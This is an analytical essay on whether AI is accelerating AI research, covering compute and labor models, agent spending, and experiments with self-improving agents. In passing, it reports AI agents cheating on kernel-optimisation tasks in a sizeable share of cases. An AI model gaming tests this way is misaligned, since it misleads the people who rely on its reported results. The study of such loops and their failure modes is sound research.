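METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and Tadepalli counts the effect of that extra compute separately. The calculation uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

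software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

With compute fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times as much labor. If compute doubles too, it takes only twice as much. Anthropic may therefore have avoided a bottleneck by buying enough chips. If so, we can't infer from its experience how far extra agents would get with fixed compute.

In the same model, 25% more labor speeds up progress by 13%, close to the figures in the table above. This agreement is not independent evidence against a strict bottleneck, because Greenblatt sets σ to exactly 1 in the formula and so assumes that extra labor always helps.

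### What developers spend on research agents

Developers now run enough research agents for a 20% saving to matter. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. In November, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest use reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, since customer prices normally include a profit margin.

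This level of use is recent. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median token use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Before June, agents in the research organization ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

How much research labor cheaper agents add depends on how much their time is worth. Making agents 20% cheaper would increase total research labor by 19% if an hour of agent time were worth as much as an hour of a researcher's time, and by 6% if it were worth a tenth as much. The value probably varies a lot by task. In the six months to July, more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Running more agents can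 therefore also mean more work for the people who supervise them.

OpenAI's number of agents is growing much faster than any single inference optimization could account for. Emberson found that it was doubling every month. A 20% price cut lets the same budget run 25% more agents, which is about ten days of growth at that rate.

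## Can efficiency gains alone sustain acceleration?

Efficiency gains alone probably can't sustain acceleration as long as some research tasks still need people. If AI only gets cheaper to run, a developer gets more of the work AI can already do, but everything else takes as long as before. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli calculates how quickly AI would also have to take over new tasks for acceleration to continue. He estimates that AI has recently done so fast enough, and that efficiency growth is the more limiting factor.

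### Cheaper work and new work

A faster kernel lets an AI system produce the same output with fewer chip-hours, without adding new capabilities. A better optimizer, such as Muon, also saves compute because the model reaches a given loss in fewer training steps.

The transformer is harder to classify because it was an efficiency gain over the LSTM that, in practice, gave AI new abilities. The gain grew with the size of the training run, and an LSTM as good as today's models would have cost too much for anyone to train. New training methods can add abilities more directly. OpenAI's o1 was much more capable than GPT-4o despite having the same pretraining loss, probably because of reinforcement learning.

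A developer can also make a model more capable by using the savings for more training. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents improved the training code of a small language model under a fixed time limit. One agent found that the attention layers restricted to nearby text were running on slow, general-purpose code. It changed them to cover the whole text so that all 12 layers could use a fast attention kernel. Later trials used the freed time to train on more text. The first big increase in text raised the model's score on a set of language tests by 0.033, the largest single gain in a search that raised the score from 0.162 to 0.224.

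The kernel probably accounts for only part of the improvement. The agents raised the target ratio of training text to model size from 12 to 130, which seems like a larger increase than faster attention alone would allow, so the original code may have left part of its time limit unused.

Where to draw the line between capability and efficiency also depends on the purpose. Eth and Davidson count any improvement in the quality of AI's work as a gain in capability. Tadepalli limits capability to the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If AI that already writes code starts to write better code at the same cost, he counts that as a gain in efficiency, because he assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a single task.

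### Research as many tasks

The Jones equation measures all research effort in one unit, so it implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it means that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same doubt applies to replacing a strong AI system with many copies of a weak one.

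His model therefore splits research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. People can do every task, while AI can do only a share *α* (alpha) of them. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. If a developer has *L* human researchers, and its chips do the work of *X* more, its research output is

(*α*^(1/σ) × *X*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *α*)^(1/σ) × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

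Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It is below 1 (0.61 in Tadepalli's baseline), so extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another.

The formula holds while AI does all the tasks it can and people do the rest. If AI can do so many tasks that there isn't enough AI labor for them all, people help with those tasks too, and output is *L* + *X*. The table gives output relative to what the human researchers would achieve alone, with σ = 0.61.

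| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor equal to human labor | 10 times human labor | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 4.3× | 5.5× | 5.9× |
| 80% | 2× | 9.9× | 33× | 62× |
| 95% | 2× | 11× | 91× | 2,170× |

Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and only its efficiency improves. Increasing AI labor from 10× to 100× then raises output by just 27%, and no amount of AI labor can raise output beyond 5.9×. This is because the human researchers have already moved to the other half of the tasks and can't work any faster. Economists call this the *Baumol effect*, which is similar to Amdahl's law.

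If AI learns new tasks but gets no more efficient, the same chips have to be spread across more tasks. With AI labor equal to human labor, output therefore stays at 2× whether AI can do 50% or 95% of the tasks. Efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers available, just as population growth increases the number of human researchers.

### Two conditions for acceleration

Since improvements also get harder to find, both kinds of progress have to outpace the rising difficulty. Tadepalli shows that progress accelerates indefinitely with fixed chips and staff only if both of these ratios exceed 1:

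efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

The first ratio is the *r* of the Jones equation, applied to inference. If the second exceeds 1, each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the ceiling in the last column of the table. In the long run, the smaller ratio determines whether progress speeds up. A developer with high efficiency returns and low capability returns could still accelerate for a while before the human-only tasks slowed it down.

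In this model, progress can accelerate even though the human-only share of tasks never reaches zero, as long as that share shrinks fast enough. Researchers can estimate both growth rates today, so these conditions are easier to test than predictions about what happens after full automation.

### How fast efficiency has grown

Inference efficiency is what matters here, because it determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can run. There is little good data on it, so Tadepalli combines four estimates. The last column of the table shows the efficiency returns each estimate would give on its own. Research effort is the number of staff at leading developers, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year.

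| What researchers measured | Weight | Efficiency growth per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute for a fixed score on science questions | 1/2 | 3.2× | 1.36 |
| Training compute for a fixed performance in language | 1/6 | 2.7× | 1.15 |
| Training compute for a fixed performance in image recognition | 1/6 | 2.5× | 1.07 |
| Only those training improvements that help equally at any scale | 1/6 | 1.1× | 0.10 |

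Together, the estimates give returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. This result depends more on the choice of data than on the model. Leaving out the last estimate would put it well above 1. Counting experiment compute as part of research effort would lower it to 0.8, because that compute has grown faster than staff.

### How fast AI has taken over new tasks

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks and which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2023 to 2025, the time horizon of the best AI systems doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which doesn't count in a model that holds chips fixed.

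Converting horizons into a share of tasks requires knowing how much research time goes into long tasks. In the tasks that METR timed with human experts, the total hours fall quickly as tasks get longer. If research is similar, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. The capability returns come to 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The 60% rests on very little data. Tadepalli fits it to tasks longer than four hours. METR had timed only 15 of these, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR's tasks have a clear goal and an automatic score, while a research project can take months and may not have either. If more of the work consists of such projects, AI takes over a smaller share of it with each doubling of the horizon.

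The value of σ is also a guess, taken from a model of the wider economy. It matters less than one might expect, because even with σ at 0, the strictest possible bottleneck, the capability returns would be about 1.35.

### Why 49% is not a probability

To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published estimates.

| Which conditions hold | Share of draws |
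|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Only the capability condition | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that he chose using noisy data about past progress, and it assumes that the model itself is right. He warns that it is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration. Different but equally defensible ranges could make the share much higher or lower.

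Efficiency returns were smaller than capability returns in 80% of draws. This result is more robust because it doesn't depend on either value being above 1, and an error in the growth of research effort affects both equally. But the gap is smaller than in the baseline. The median capability return across the draws was 2.01, compared with 3.45 in the baseline, because the baseline uses values that are favorable compared with most of the ranges.

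On its own, uncertainty about efficiency growth accounted for 45% of the variation in whether progress accelerated. Both conditions held in 85% of the draws with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth. A good measurement of how quickly inference gets more efficient would help answer this question more than better data on everything else in the model.

The model leaves out two of the main uses of compute, training new models and running experiments. If experiment compute is a bottleneck, progress could stall even with both conditions met. Tadepalli also treats the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing research directions only as an efficiency gain on that one task, so acceleration could be more likely than his results suggest.

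### What faster kernels can contribute

In this model, kernel and serving improvements that speed up inference look more valuable than their small share of the computing bill suggests. They increase the number of AI researchers each chip can run, and Tadepalli finds the shortfall in efficiency. His baseline is so close to the threshold that lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out self-sustaining acceleration. A kernel that speeds up only training, like the one AlphaEvolve improved for Gemini, has no effect in the model, which doesn't include training compute.

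But the condition requires efficiency to keep doubling, and kernel optimizations can't sustain that for long. Inference code that already runs at 40% of the speed its chips allow can become at most 2.5 times faster, which equals only one year of efficiency growth at Tadepalli's baseline rate. Further growth would have to come from other sources, such as smaller models that do the same work.

Faster kernels also don't change the share of tasks that AI can do. Tadepalli assumes that a single level of technology drives both efficiency and capability, which is reasonable for AI progress as a whole. But his estimate of capability growth comes from years in which people also invented new ways to train models, so it would not apply if AI systems mainly discovered faster kernels.

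### Do AI agents change how models learn?

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can improve the training algorithm. They distinguish three kinds of work: systems (such as kernels), data, and algorithms, which include the goal a model trains toward and the rule for updating its parameters. They argue that if AI self-improvement is to compound, most of the compounding has to come from algorithms, because hardware limits systems work and the supply of human text limits data work.

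That argument separates faster kernels from new algorithms a little too sharply. Later training runs also benefit from a faster kernel, at least until the next chip, and new algorithms, like kernel improvements, get harder to find. The distinction also differs from Tadepalli's. Many better training algorithms, including most optimizers, reach the same result with less compute, so they count as efficiency gains under his definition.

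Each agent had four hours on one chip to improve the training code of an existing research project. The ten projects ranged from teaching a language model to write code to removing parameters from a finished model. The agents could test ideas with a quick, approximate measure. The researchers then ran the submitted code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with a test the agents could not run. A score of 0.1 matches the project's original algorithm, and 1 is a perfect result.

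The average score was 0.166, and more than 40% of the attempts did worse than the original code. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, at 0.250. These low scores are less bad than they look, because a perfect score is often out of reach. On one task, a perfect score would require a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve every problem in a coding test.

What the agents chose to change is more informative. A language model sorted 263 submissions by their code changes:

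| What the submission changed | Submissions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only how the run goes (length, settings, which version of the model to keep) | 141 | 0.126 |
| How the model learns (goal, feedback, update rule or data) | 122 | 0.226 |

The instructions asked for a better training algorithm, but more than half of the submissions left the learning method unchanged. Those that changed it scored higher, but stronger AI systems also changed it more often, so the change itself may not have caused the higher scores. The share of submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8% to 64% with more reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks, so the agents' tendency to tune only settings may not last.

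An AI agent can change how a model learns without inventing a new method. One project used reinforcement learning to train a model to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. With the project's original code, the model solved 17% of the puzzles. Several agents got it to solve all of them by training it to copy the moves of a conventional puzzle solver. This was sensible, but it only works where a solver already exists.

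Another agent had to combine 72 image-recognition models into one. It first reorganized the data, which cut the time to test a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38, and then used the faster test to compare several ways of combining the models. The 500-fold speedup directly helped the agent search for a better method. Compounding requires this kind of feedback, though here it occurred within a single four-hour session.

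### Is it mostly tuning?

Chi and colleagues also point to *autoresearch*, a program Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. In it, an AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improves, and repeats. Chi and colleagues write that in a controlled comparison, the agent's edits behaved largely like *hyperparameter tuning*, the search for good values of settings such as the learning rate.

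Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They gave every method 24 hours of chip time and ran it three times. Conventional tuning programs could change only 14 settings, while the autoresearch agent could rewrite the code. The error is in bits per byte of text, and lower is better.

| Method | What it could change | Average of the best errors |
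|---|---|---|
| Starting code | – | 0.991 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | All the training code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES, a conventional tuner | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | All the training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a conventional tuner from 2011 | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES with suggestions from Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

The agent with Opus 4.6 effectively tied with TPE, since their scores differed by 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between runs. The agent could rewrite the whole program, but this gave it no measurable advantage over adjusting 14 numbers. It may have mostly been tuning, but an agent could also reach the same score by changing the model's design and tuning it badly. Ferreira and colleagues did not classify the edits, so the result doesn't establish which happened.

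In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) compared agents that could change anything in the training code with agents that could only tune settings. On English text, tuning accounted for 19% of the total improvement and changes to the model's design for 81%. On text descriptions of molecules, the agents that could only tune settings did better than those that could change anything.

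So AI agents can do more than tune, but whether this helps depends on the problem. The models in this experiment had only about 8.6 million parameters, however, and some of the successful design changes were techniques that language models already use. Ning and colleagues likewise report that their agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as novel as the transformer.

### New algorithms that agents have found

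In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the main training settings fixed, so their agents could improve results only by changing the reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents tried 63 variants of a standard algorithm on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The best variant raised the model's weighted score on six mathematics tests from 47.8 to 52.5.

This is a real change to the algorithm, but the size of the gain is doubtful. More than two-thirds of it comes from a single 30-problem exam, on which the model solved 13 problems instead of 8. A problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. The researchers also used the weighted score to choose among the variants, so the winner's score was probably partly luck.

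Other searches have had trouble finding algorithms that work beyond the tests used to develop them. In *RSI-Opt* (2026), agents that rewrote optimizers kept improving on their practice tasks, but their performance on new tasks peaked early. One search in *CliffSearch* (2026) ended up selecting Adam, the standard optimizer it had started from.

The strongest counterexample is *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026), in which Liu, An and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to run a team of 16 AI researchers, each with a background in a different field. They worked on *linear attention*, in which a model keeps a fixed-size summary of the text instead of comparing each new token with all the earlier ones. The team trained and tested 63 designs with about 150 million parameters. The best one adds a second, simpler memory to an existing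 design and updates it first, so that the main memory only has to correct the remaining error.

Liu and colleagues then trained the new design with 1.3 billion parameters, using the same compute as for the design it started from.

| Test at 1.3 billion parameters | Original design | AI-discovered design |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions | 52.7% | 54.5% |
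| Finding planted facts in a long text | 66.9% | 67.3% |
| Finding information in real documents | 32.5% | 33.4% |

*Perplexity* is another measure of prediction error, and the improvement corresponds to a 0.7% lower loss. The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 implies that a developer would otherwise need roughly 15% more training compute to achieve that. This conversion is very rough, but it suggests a much larger saving than the 1% from AlphaEvolve's kernel. The gain also held after a ninefold increase in model size, though the advantage in finding planted facts shrank from 4 percentage points to less than half a point.

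The team of AI agents found its best design in round 68 of 80. When the researchers repeated the search without giving the agents different scientific backgrounds, the agents found nothing better after round 22. The researchers apparently ran each version only once, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, an AI team was making progress late in a search for a new model design, where the hardware limit on kernels doesn't apply. The discovery mainly makes a small model somewhat better for the same compute, which in Tadepalli's terms is a gain in efficiency. Liu and colleagues did not test whether it lets AI do any research task it couldn't do before.

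## What happened when systems improved themselves?

Several AI systems have made themselves measurably better, and some of the gains held up on tests that were not used in the search. It is less clear whether the improved systems were also better at finding the next improvement. The company Weco AI tested this directly and found no advantage, though a few smaller experiments found one.

### The AlphaEvolve–Gemini loop

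Google's loop compounds only if Gemini finds code that lets it be trained with less compute, the saved compute makes a later Gemini better, and the better Gemini helps AlphaEvolve find more such code.

Google has documented the first step well. In the AlphaEvolve search that Novikov and colleagues described in May 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many candidate programs quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally suggested better ones. The programs only chose tile sizes for a kernel and left its arithmetic alone, so a bad program could slow the kernel but not make its results wrong. Google deployed the best program, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. There is also some evidence for the last step, because AlphaEvolve searched better with stronger models.

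Nobody has published evidence for the middle step, that the saved chip time made a later Gemini better. Google has not said what it did with that time. The effect of a 1% saving would probably be too small to measure.

The loop is also slow. Novikov and colleagues estimate that each pass takes months, probably because Google has to train a new model first, so there was time for only a few passes between the first results and the follow-up of May 2026. In the follow-up, they reported that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing fast memory, a job that had taken people months. This compares AlphaEvolve with people, so it doesn't show compounding. To show that, Google would have to give an old and a new AlphaEvolve the same problem and the same compute, and work out how much of the difference came from the earlier savings.

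Some AI discoveries don't speed up AI progress because they would have been made anyway. In 2025, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Google's ordinary design software independently found the same simplification at a later stage, so the chip would have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

There may be stronger ways for one version to improve the next than making training cheaper. Novikov and colleagues suggest training future models on what AlphaEvolve finds, so that the models can produce similar solutions without a long search. This would pass on skill instead of a 1% saving in training, but they describe it as a next step and report no results. AlphaEvolve also contains a much faster loop, in which the language model rewrites some of the instructions in its own prompts during a search. Switching this loop off made the search worse, but Novikov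 and colleagues did not test whether better instructions led to still better ones.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

An AI agent can change its own code in minutes, without waiting for a new model. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an early version of this idea, the *Gödel machine*, which can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so later systems test their changes instead.

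STOP (2024) is a program that uses a language model to improve other programs and then takes itself as input. According to *Dalek* (2026), its average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code and tests each new version on programming problems. It keeps an archive of versions instead of only the best one, so several lines of development can continue in parallel. Its designers assumed that getting better at programming also makes an agent better at reprogramming itself.

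That assumption may fail, because choosing a useful change takes different skills from writing it. The later *Hyperagents* system therefore also lets the agent edit the part that proposes changes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the main difficulty with this approach as checking that a change helps later rounds.

### AIDE²: seven accepted rewrites in eight days

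Weco AI's AIDE² tests its agents on AI research itself. It has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed dollar budget to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model or solves a scheduling puzzle. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one. The new agent works through the same tasks, and AIDE² keeps it if its grade is higher.

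The grade comes from data that the research agent never sees. This matters because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current best agent on the visible scores.

Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco AI's staff had developed over two years. The underlying models did not change. Claude Opus 4.7 ran the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash ran the inner one.

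However, the human-built agent wrote all 99 rewrites. It edited the improved agents' code, but they never took over the editing. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) cites a distinction between structural and effective recursion. Recursion is *structural* if a revised system controls a later round of improvement, and *effective* if that system also produces better successors than the old one would have. By these definitions, the eight-day run was neither structurally nor effectively recursive.

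The seven acceptances also don't show on their own that the agent improved. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a loop that keeps every new high score would accept about 4.2 of 99 rewrites even if every rewrite were only as good as the original and the grades differed only by chance. AIDE² accepted seven in the main run and two and four in two further runs, an average of 4.3. The calculation doesn't fit AIDE² exactly, since many of its rewrites were clearly worse than the original or crashed, which makes lucky acceptances rarer.

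The results on outside benchmarks can, because they had no influence on which rewrites AIDE² kept. Higher scores are better, and the table gives one standard error for each.

| Agent | Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | Machine learning contests (MLE-Bench) | Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | Research code (FML-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0% ± 0.9 |
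| After step 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7% ± 1.2 |
| Final agent (step 85) | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

The gains are real and extend to weather forecasting, which was not among the tasks used for selection. But nearly all of them came early. By step 47, the agent had made 70% of its total gain in the programming contests and essentially all of it on the other three benchmarks. The human-built agent did no better in the programming contests than the simple starting agent, so it was easy to beat there. On research code, the final agent only matched the human-built one.

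The rewrites mostly fixed practical problems. The starting agent always built on its best program so far and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent alternated between five strategies and read a short summary of its history instead. The summary made prompts up to 50 times shorter by the end of a run, which left money for more attempts. The rewrites also repaired a scoring script that failed an entire task whenever a single test case failed. Some of the rise in the internal grade may therefore come from better scoring rather than better research, though that can't explain the outside results.

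The drop in cheating on kernel tasks mentioned earlier, from 55% to 32%, also came from this run, although AIDE² never selected for it. The human-built agent cheated in 39% of cases. The drop was from 21 to 12 out of only 38 cases, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

### The ignition test

Weco AI then tested whether an improved agent is better at improving agents, in an experiment it called an *ignition test*. It put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Both started from the step-47 agent's code, and each had three runs of 50 steps.

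| Agent in charge | Average final grade | Steps until the average neared its final level |
|---|---|---|
| Step-47 agent | 0.780 | about 20 |
| Human-built agent | 0.782 | about 40 |

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* calls the result inconclusive. The final grades are practically the same. A real difference in speed would matter a lot, because an agent that needs half as many steps could complete twice as many passes in the same time. But accepted rewrites come at irregular intervals, and with three runs, one lucky rewrite can shift the average.

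The final grades may also be a poor way to compare the two agents. The main run was almost a fourth run for the human-built agent, since that agent spent the last 52 steps improving on the step-47 agent, and it finished at 0.778. Results this close together suggest that the tasks or the fixed model may prevent grades from rising much above 0.78. If so, a much better agent would finish with about the same grade, and only its speed could show that it was better.

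The choice of opponent also limits the test. It compared the step-47 agent with one that humans had developed over two years, but never ran the starting agent in the outer loop. If the starting agent would have done much worse than the human-built one, a draw would mean that AIDE² had raised its own ability to improve agents to the human level in about four days, which would be a strong sign of feedback. If the starting agent would have done just as well, the 47 steps added nothing to that ability. The published runs fit both possibilities.

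### What a decisive test would need

Chen, Zhu and Zheng call the right experiment a *swap test*. In this test, researchers give an earlier and a later version of the improving agent the same system to improve and the same budget, then measure the two resulting systems on tasks that neither version used to choose its changes.

A single run is not enough to tell whether an agent is getting better at improving a system, because the agent and the system change together. If an early agent raises a score by 0.1 and a later one raises it by 0.8, the later agent may be better, or the system may have reached a point where any agent would have gained 0.8. Gains can also shrink because the system is close to its limit, even while the agent gets better.

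A decisive test also needs many runs. If, for illustration, final grades varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, detecting a true difference of 0.01 with 80% probability would take about 16 runs of each agent. Detecting a difference of 0.005 would take about 63 runs of each. At roughly four days per run, the pace of AIDE²'s main run, the larger test would take about 500 days of running time in total, though the runs could be done in parallel. Weco AI says a conclusive comparison would have been prohibitively expensive, partly because it would also have to test every final agent on outside benchmarks.

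Few researchers have run even a small swap test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claim to have produced a better improver, only four compared it with an earlier version, using the same starting point and equal budgets. Three found the later version better, and the fourth, STOP, had mixed results.

One of the four, MetaRSI, made two copies of a system and had the original improver work on one and an updated improver work on the other. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, or 47% more. Compounding requires this kind of feedback, and this comparison is better evidence of it than a long series of rising scores, though it covers only one step. If the next two improvers added 7.6 and 7.7 points from the same start, each update would be helping less than the one before.

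To detect that, researchers have to repeat the swap test over several generations. Two other studies came close by testing several successive improvers on the same starting system. The later improvers did better, but neither study states that the budgets were equal. There may also be publication bias, since 22 of the 23 studies that made any such comparison reported results in favor of their own method.

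### A thousand agents waiting to test their kernels

CompoundingKernel, the Amazon system that wrote kernels for NVIDIA's B200, ran more than a thousand agents at once. Each took an existing kernel and one suggested change, wrote a new version and timed it on a real chip. A controlling agent for each problem read the archive of earlier attempts and chose what to try next. Other agents looked for faults in the search software and fixed them, with human approval.

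Early in the project, agents had reserved every chip and about five more jobs were waiting for each one, but the chips were busy only 13% of the time. This was because each agent held its chip while a CPU compiled the code, and for another 12 to 15 seconds while a session started. After a restart that moved this work out of the reserved time and made several other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many kernels per hour on the same chips. Adding agents would probably have made the queue longer. Qu and colleagues conclude that the supply of reliable measurements limits the search, but they didn't test this by varying the number of agents.

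A comparison of two ways to run the search supports the same conclusion. Given equal time, a language model that chose the next steps beat a fixed selection rule on 35 of 38 problems, but it also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. After an equal number of attempts, the model was ahead on only 15 of the 38 problems, so its choices were no better than the rule's.

The restart came closest to compounding in this project because it sped up every later search instead of one kernel. But removing that work from the queue was a one-time gain. A later restart more than doubled the testing rate again, but part of that gain came from doubling the number of machines.

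Within a single problem, discoveries did build on each other. In one case, the best kernel so far was 9.7 times as fast as the baseline when an agent replaced its attention code with a new design. The first version of that design was only 1.5 times as fast as the baseline, but two attempts later it reached 14 times, and its descendants eventually reached 27. The best kernel not descended from that design reached 25, so the new design improved the final result by about 10%, or less if the search would otherwise have put more work into the other designs.

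Even so, the search soon had diminishing returns. Across all 235 problems, the first 2% of kernels tested delivered 81% of the total gain. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5 throughout, and nothing they found made that model faster or more capable. Similarly, NVIDIA's agents sped up a video model rather than the model they ran on.

### What checking costs

Checking can use more tokens than all the other work of a self-improving agent combined. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) gave agents a series of programming and computer tasks and let them learn from the tasks they had completed. They counted the tokens used for self-improvement, which they call the "RSI tax", separately from those used for the tasks. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it.

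Three of the methods test proposed changes by rerunning the agent on earlier tasks. This testing used 75%, 78% and 94% of their self-improvement tokens, or roughly 50–60% of all tokens, including those for the tasks themselves.

The table averages the results over two language models and two sets of tasks.

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost of self-improvement, as a share of the cost of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
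| No learning | 54.5% | 0% |
| Meta-Harness (rewrites the agent's code) | 57.1% | 109–329% |
| EvoSkill (builds a library of skills) | 55.4% | 144–393% |
| RRSI (rewrites the agent's code) | 55.0% | 126–347% |
| Short notes | 59.2% | under 0.4% |

The learning method that used the fewest tokens did best. After every four tasks, the agent looked at its recent failures and updated a note of at most 2,048 tokens, without testing whether the new note helped. Compared with no learning, this raised the share of tasks solved by 4.7 percentage points and used 3.6% more tokens.

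Developers still need to check changes, because an untested rewrite can break the agent, though a bad note does limited harm. The series were also short, with 15 tasks in one set and 89 in the other, so expensive improvements had few later tasks in which to help. A company that uses an improved agent millions of times can spread the cost over far more tasks. But between 24% and 53% of the three methods' self-improvement tokens went to changes that the agent never used in a later task.

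The cost of checking proposed changes limits how much a loop can speed up through better ideas. If an AI system could propose changes for free, but checking them still took 75–94% of the original cost, the same budget would pay for only 1.07 to 1.34 times as many passes. Cheaper inference helps more in this case, because checking mostly means running the agent again. It would help less if the change were a new training method, because checking that can require a training run.

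Developers could also skip self-improvement and spend the same tokens on more attempts at each task. *Dalek* cites an experiment in which automatically rewriting agent code did not consistently beat this alternative on equal budgets. Cheaper but less reliable checks can also make self-improvement less effective. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, it worked best where the checks were most reliable, as with formal proofs and software tests, and worst where models judged their own work.

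### A system that retrained its own model

AIDE² and CompoundingKernel left their language models unchanged. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) let a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, change both its agent code and its own weights (its learned parameters). Each accepted version ran the next round, so the setup was recursive. A run had up to ten three-hour rounds.

In one run, the goal was to improve the system's knowledge. Its accuracy on 500 factual questions rose from 82% to 85% after one update and to 88% after another. Each increase is about 15 more correct answers, so chance could account for part of it.

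The new version also did worse on difficult science questions, where its accuracy fell from 65% to 53%, and on computer tasks, where its success rate fell from 12% to 6%, although it got better at competition mathematics. Such losses could break a feedback loop, because an agent that knows more facts but is worse at using a computer may be a worse researcher. The environment accepted any update that ran properly, whether or not it raised performance.

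The model improved itself about as well as stronger outside agents improved it. Given the same goal of improving knowledge, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made no gain on the factual questions, and one based on the older GPT-5.6 Sol reached 86.6%. The experiment included no swap test, so we can't tell from the second step, from 85% to 88%, whether the updated model was a better improver than the original.

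### How the loops compare

| Loop | What it changed | Did model weights change? | Passes | Gain per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve–Gemini | Code that trains Gemini | Yes, with each new Gemini | No complete pass documented | Unknown |
| AIDE², main run | Agent code | No | 7 accepted rewrites | Shrank on outside benchmarks |
| AIDE², ignition test | Agent code, with an improved agent in charge | No | One change of the agent in charge | No clear change |
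| CompoundingKernel | Kernels and the search software | No | Many attempts per problem | Shrank quickly |
| RSI-Env, knowledge run | Agent code and model weights | Yes | 2 | Held at 3 points, with losses elsewhere |

Gains did not clearly grow from pass to pass in any of these loops. This is only moderate evidence against compounding, because the two loops with shrinking gains both used a fixed model. They could run out of improvements that model can find, while a better model might find more. The Gemini loop includes moving to a better model, but that step takes months and Google has published no measurements of it.

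A new model can also make earlier improvements less useful, as a new chip can with old kernels. Weco AI tested its starting and final agents with several models, on a larger budget than before. In the programming contests, the final agent scored 1,858 with the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash, beating the starting agent's 1,796 with the much stronger Claude Fable 5. In the machine learning contests, however, Fable 5 did about equally well with either agent.

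## What do AI developers claim, and what does their evidence show?

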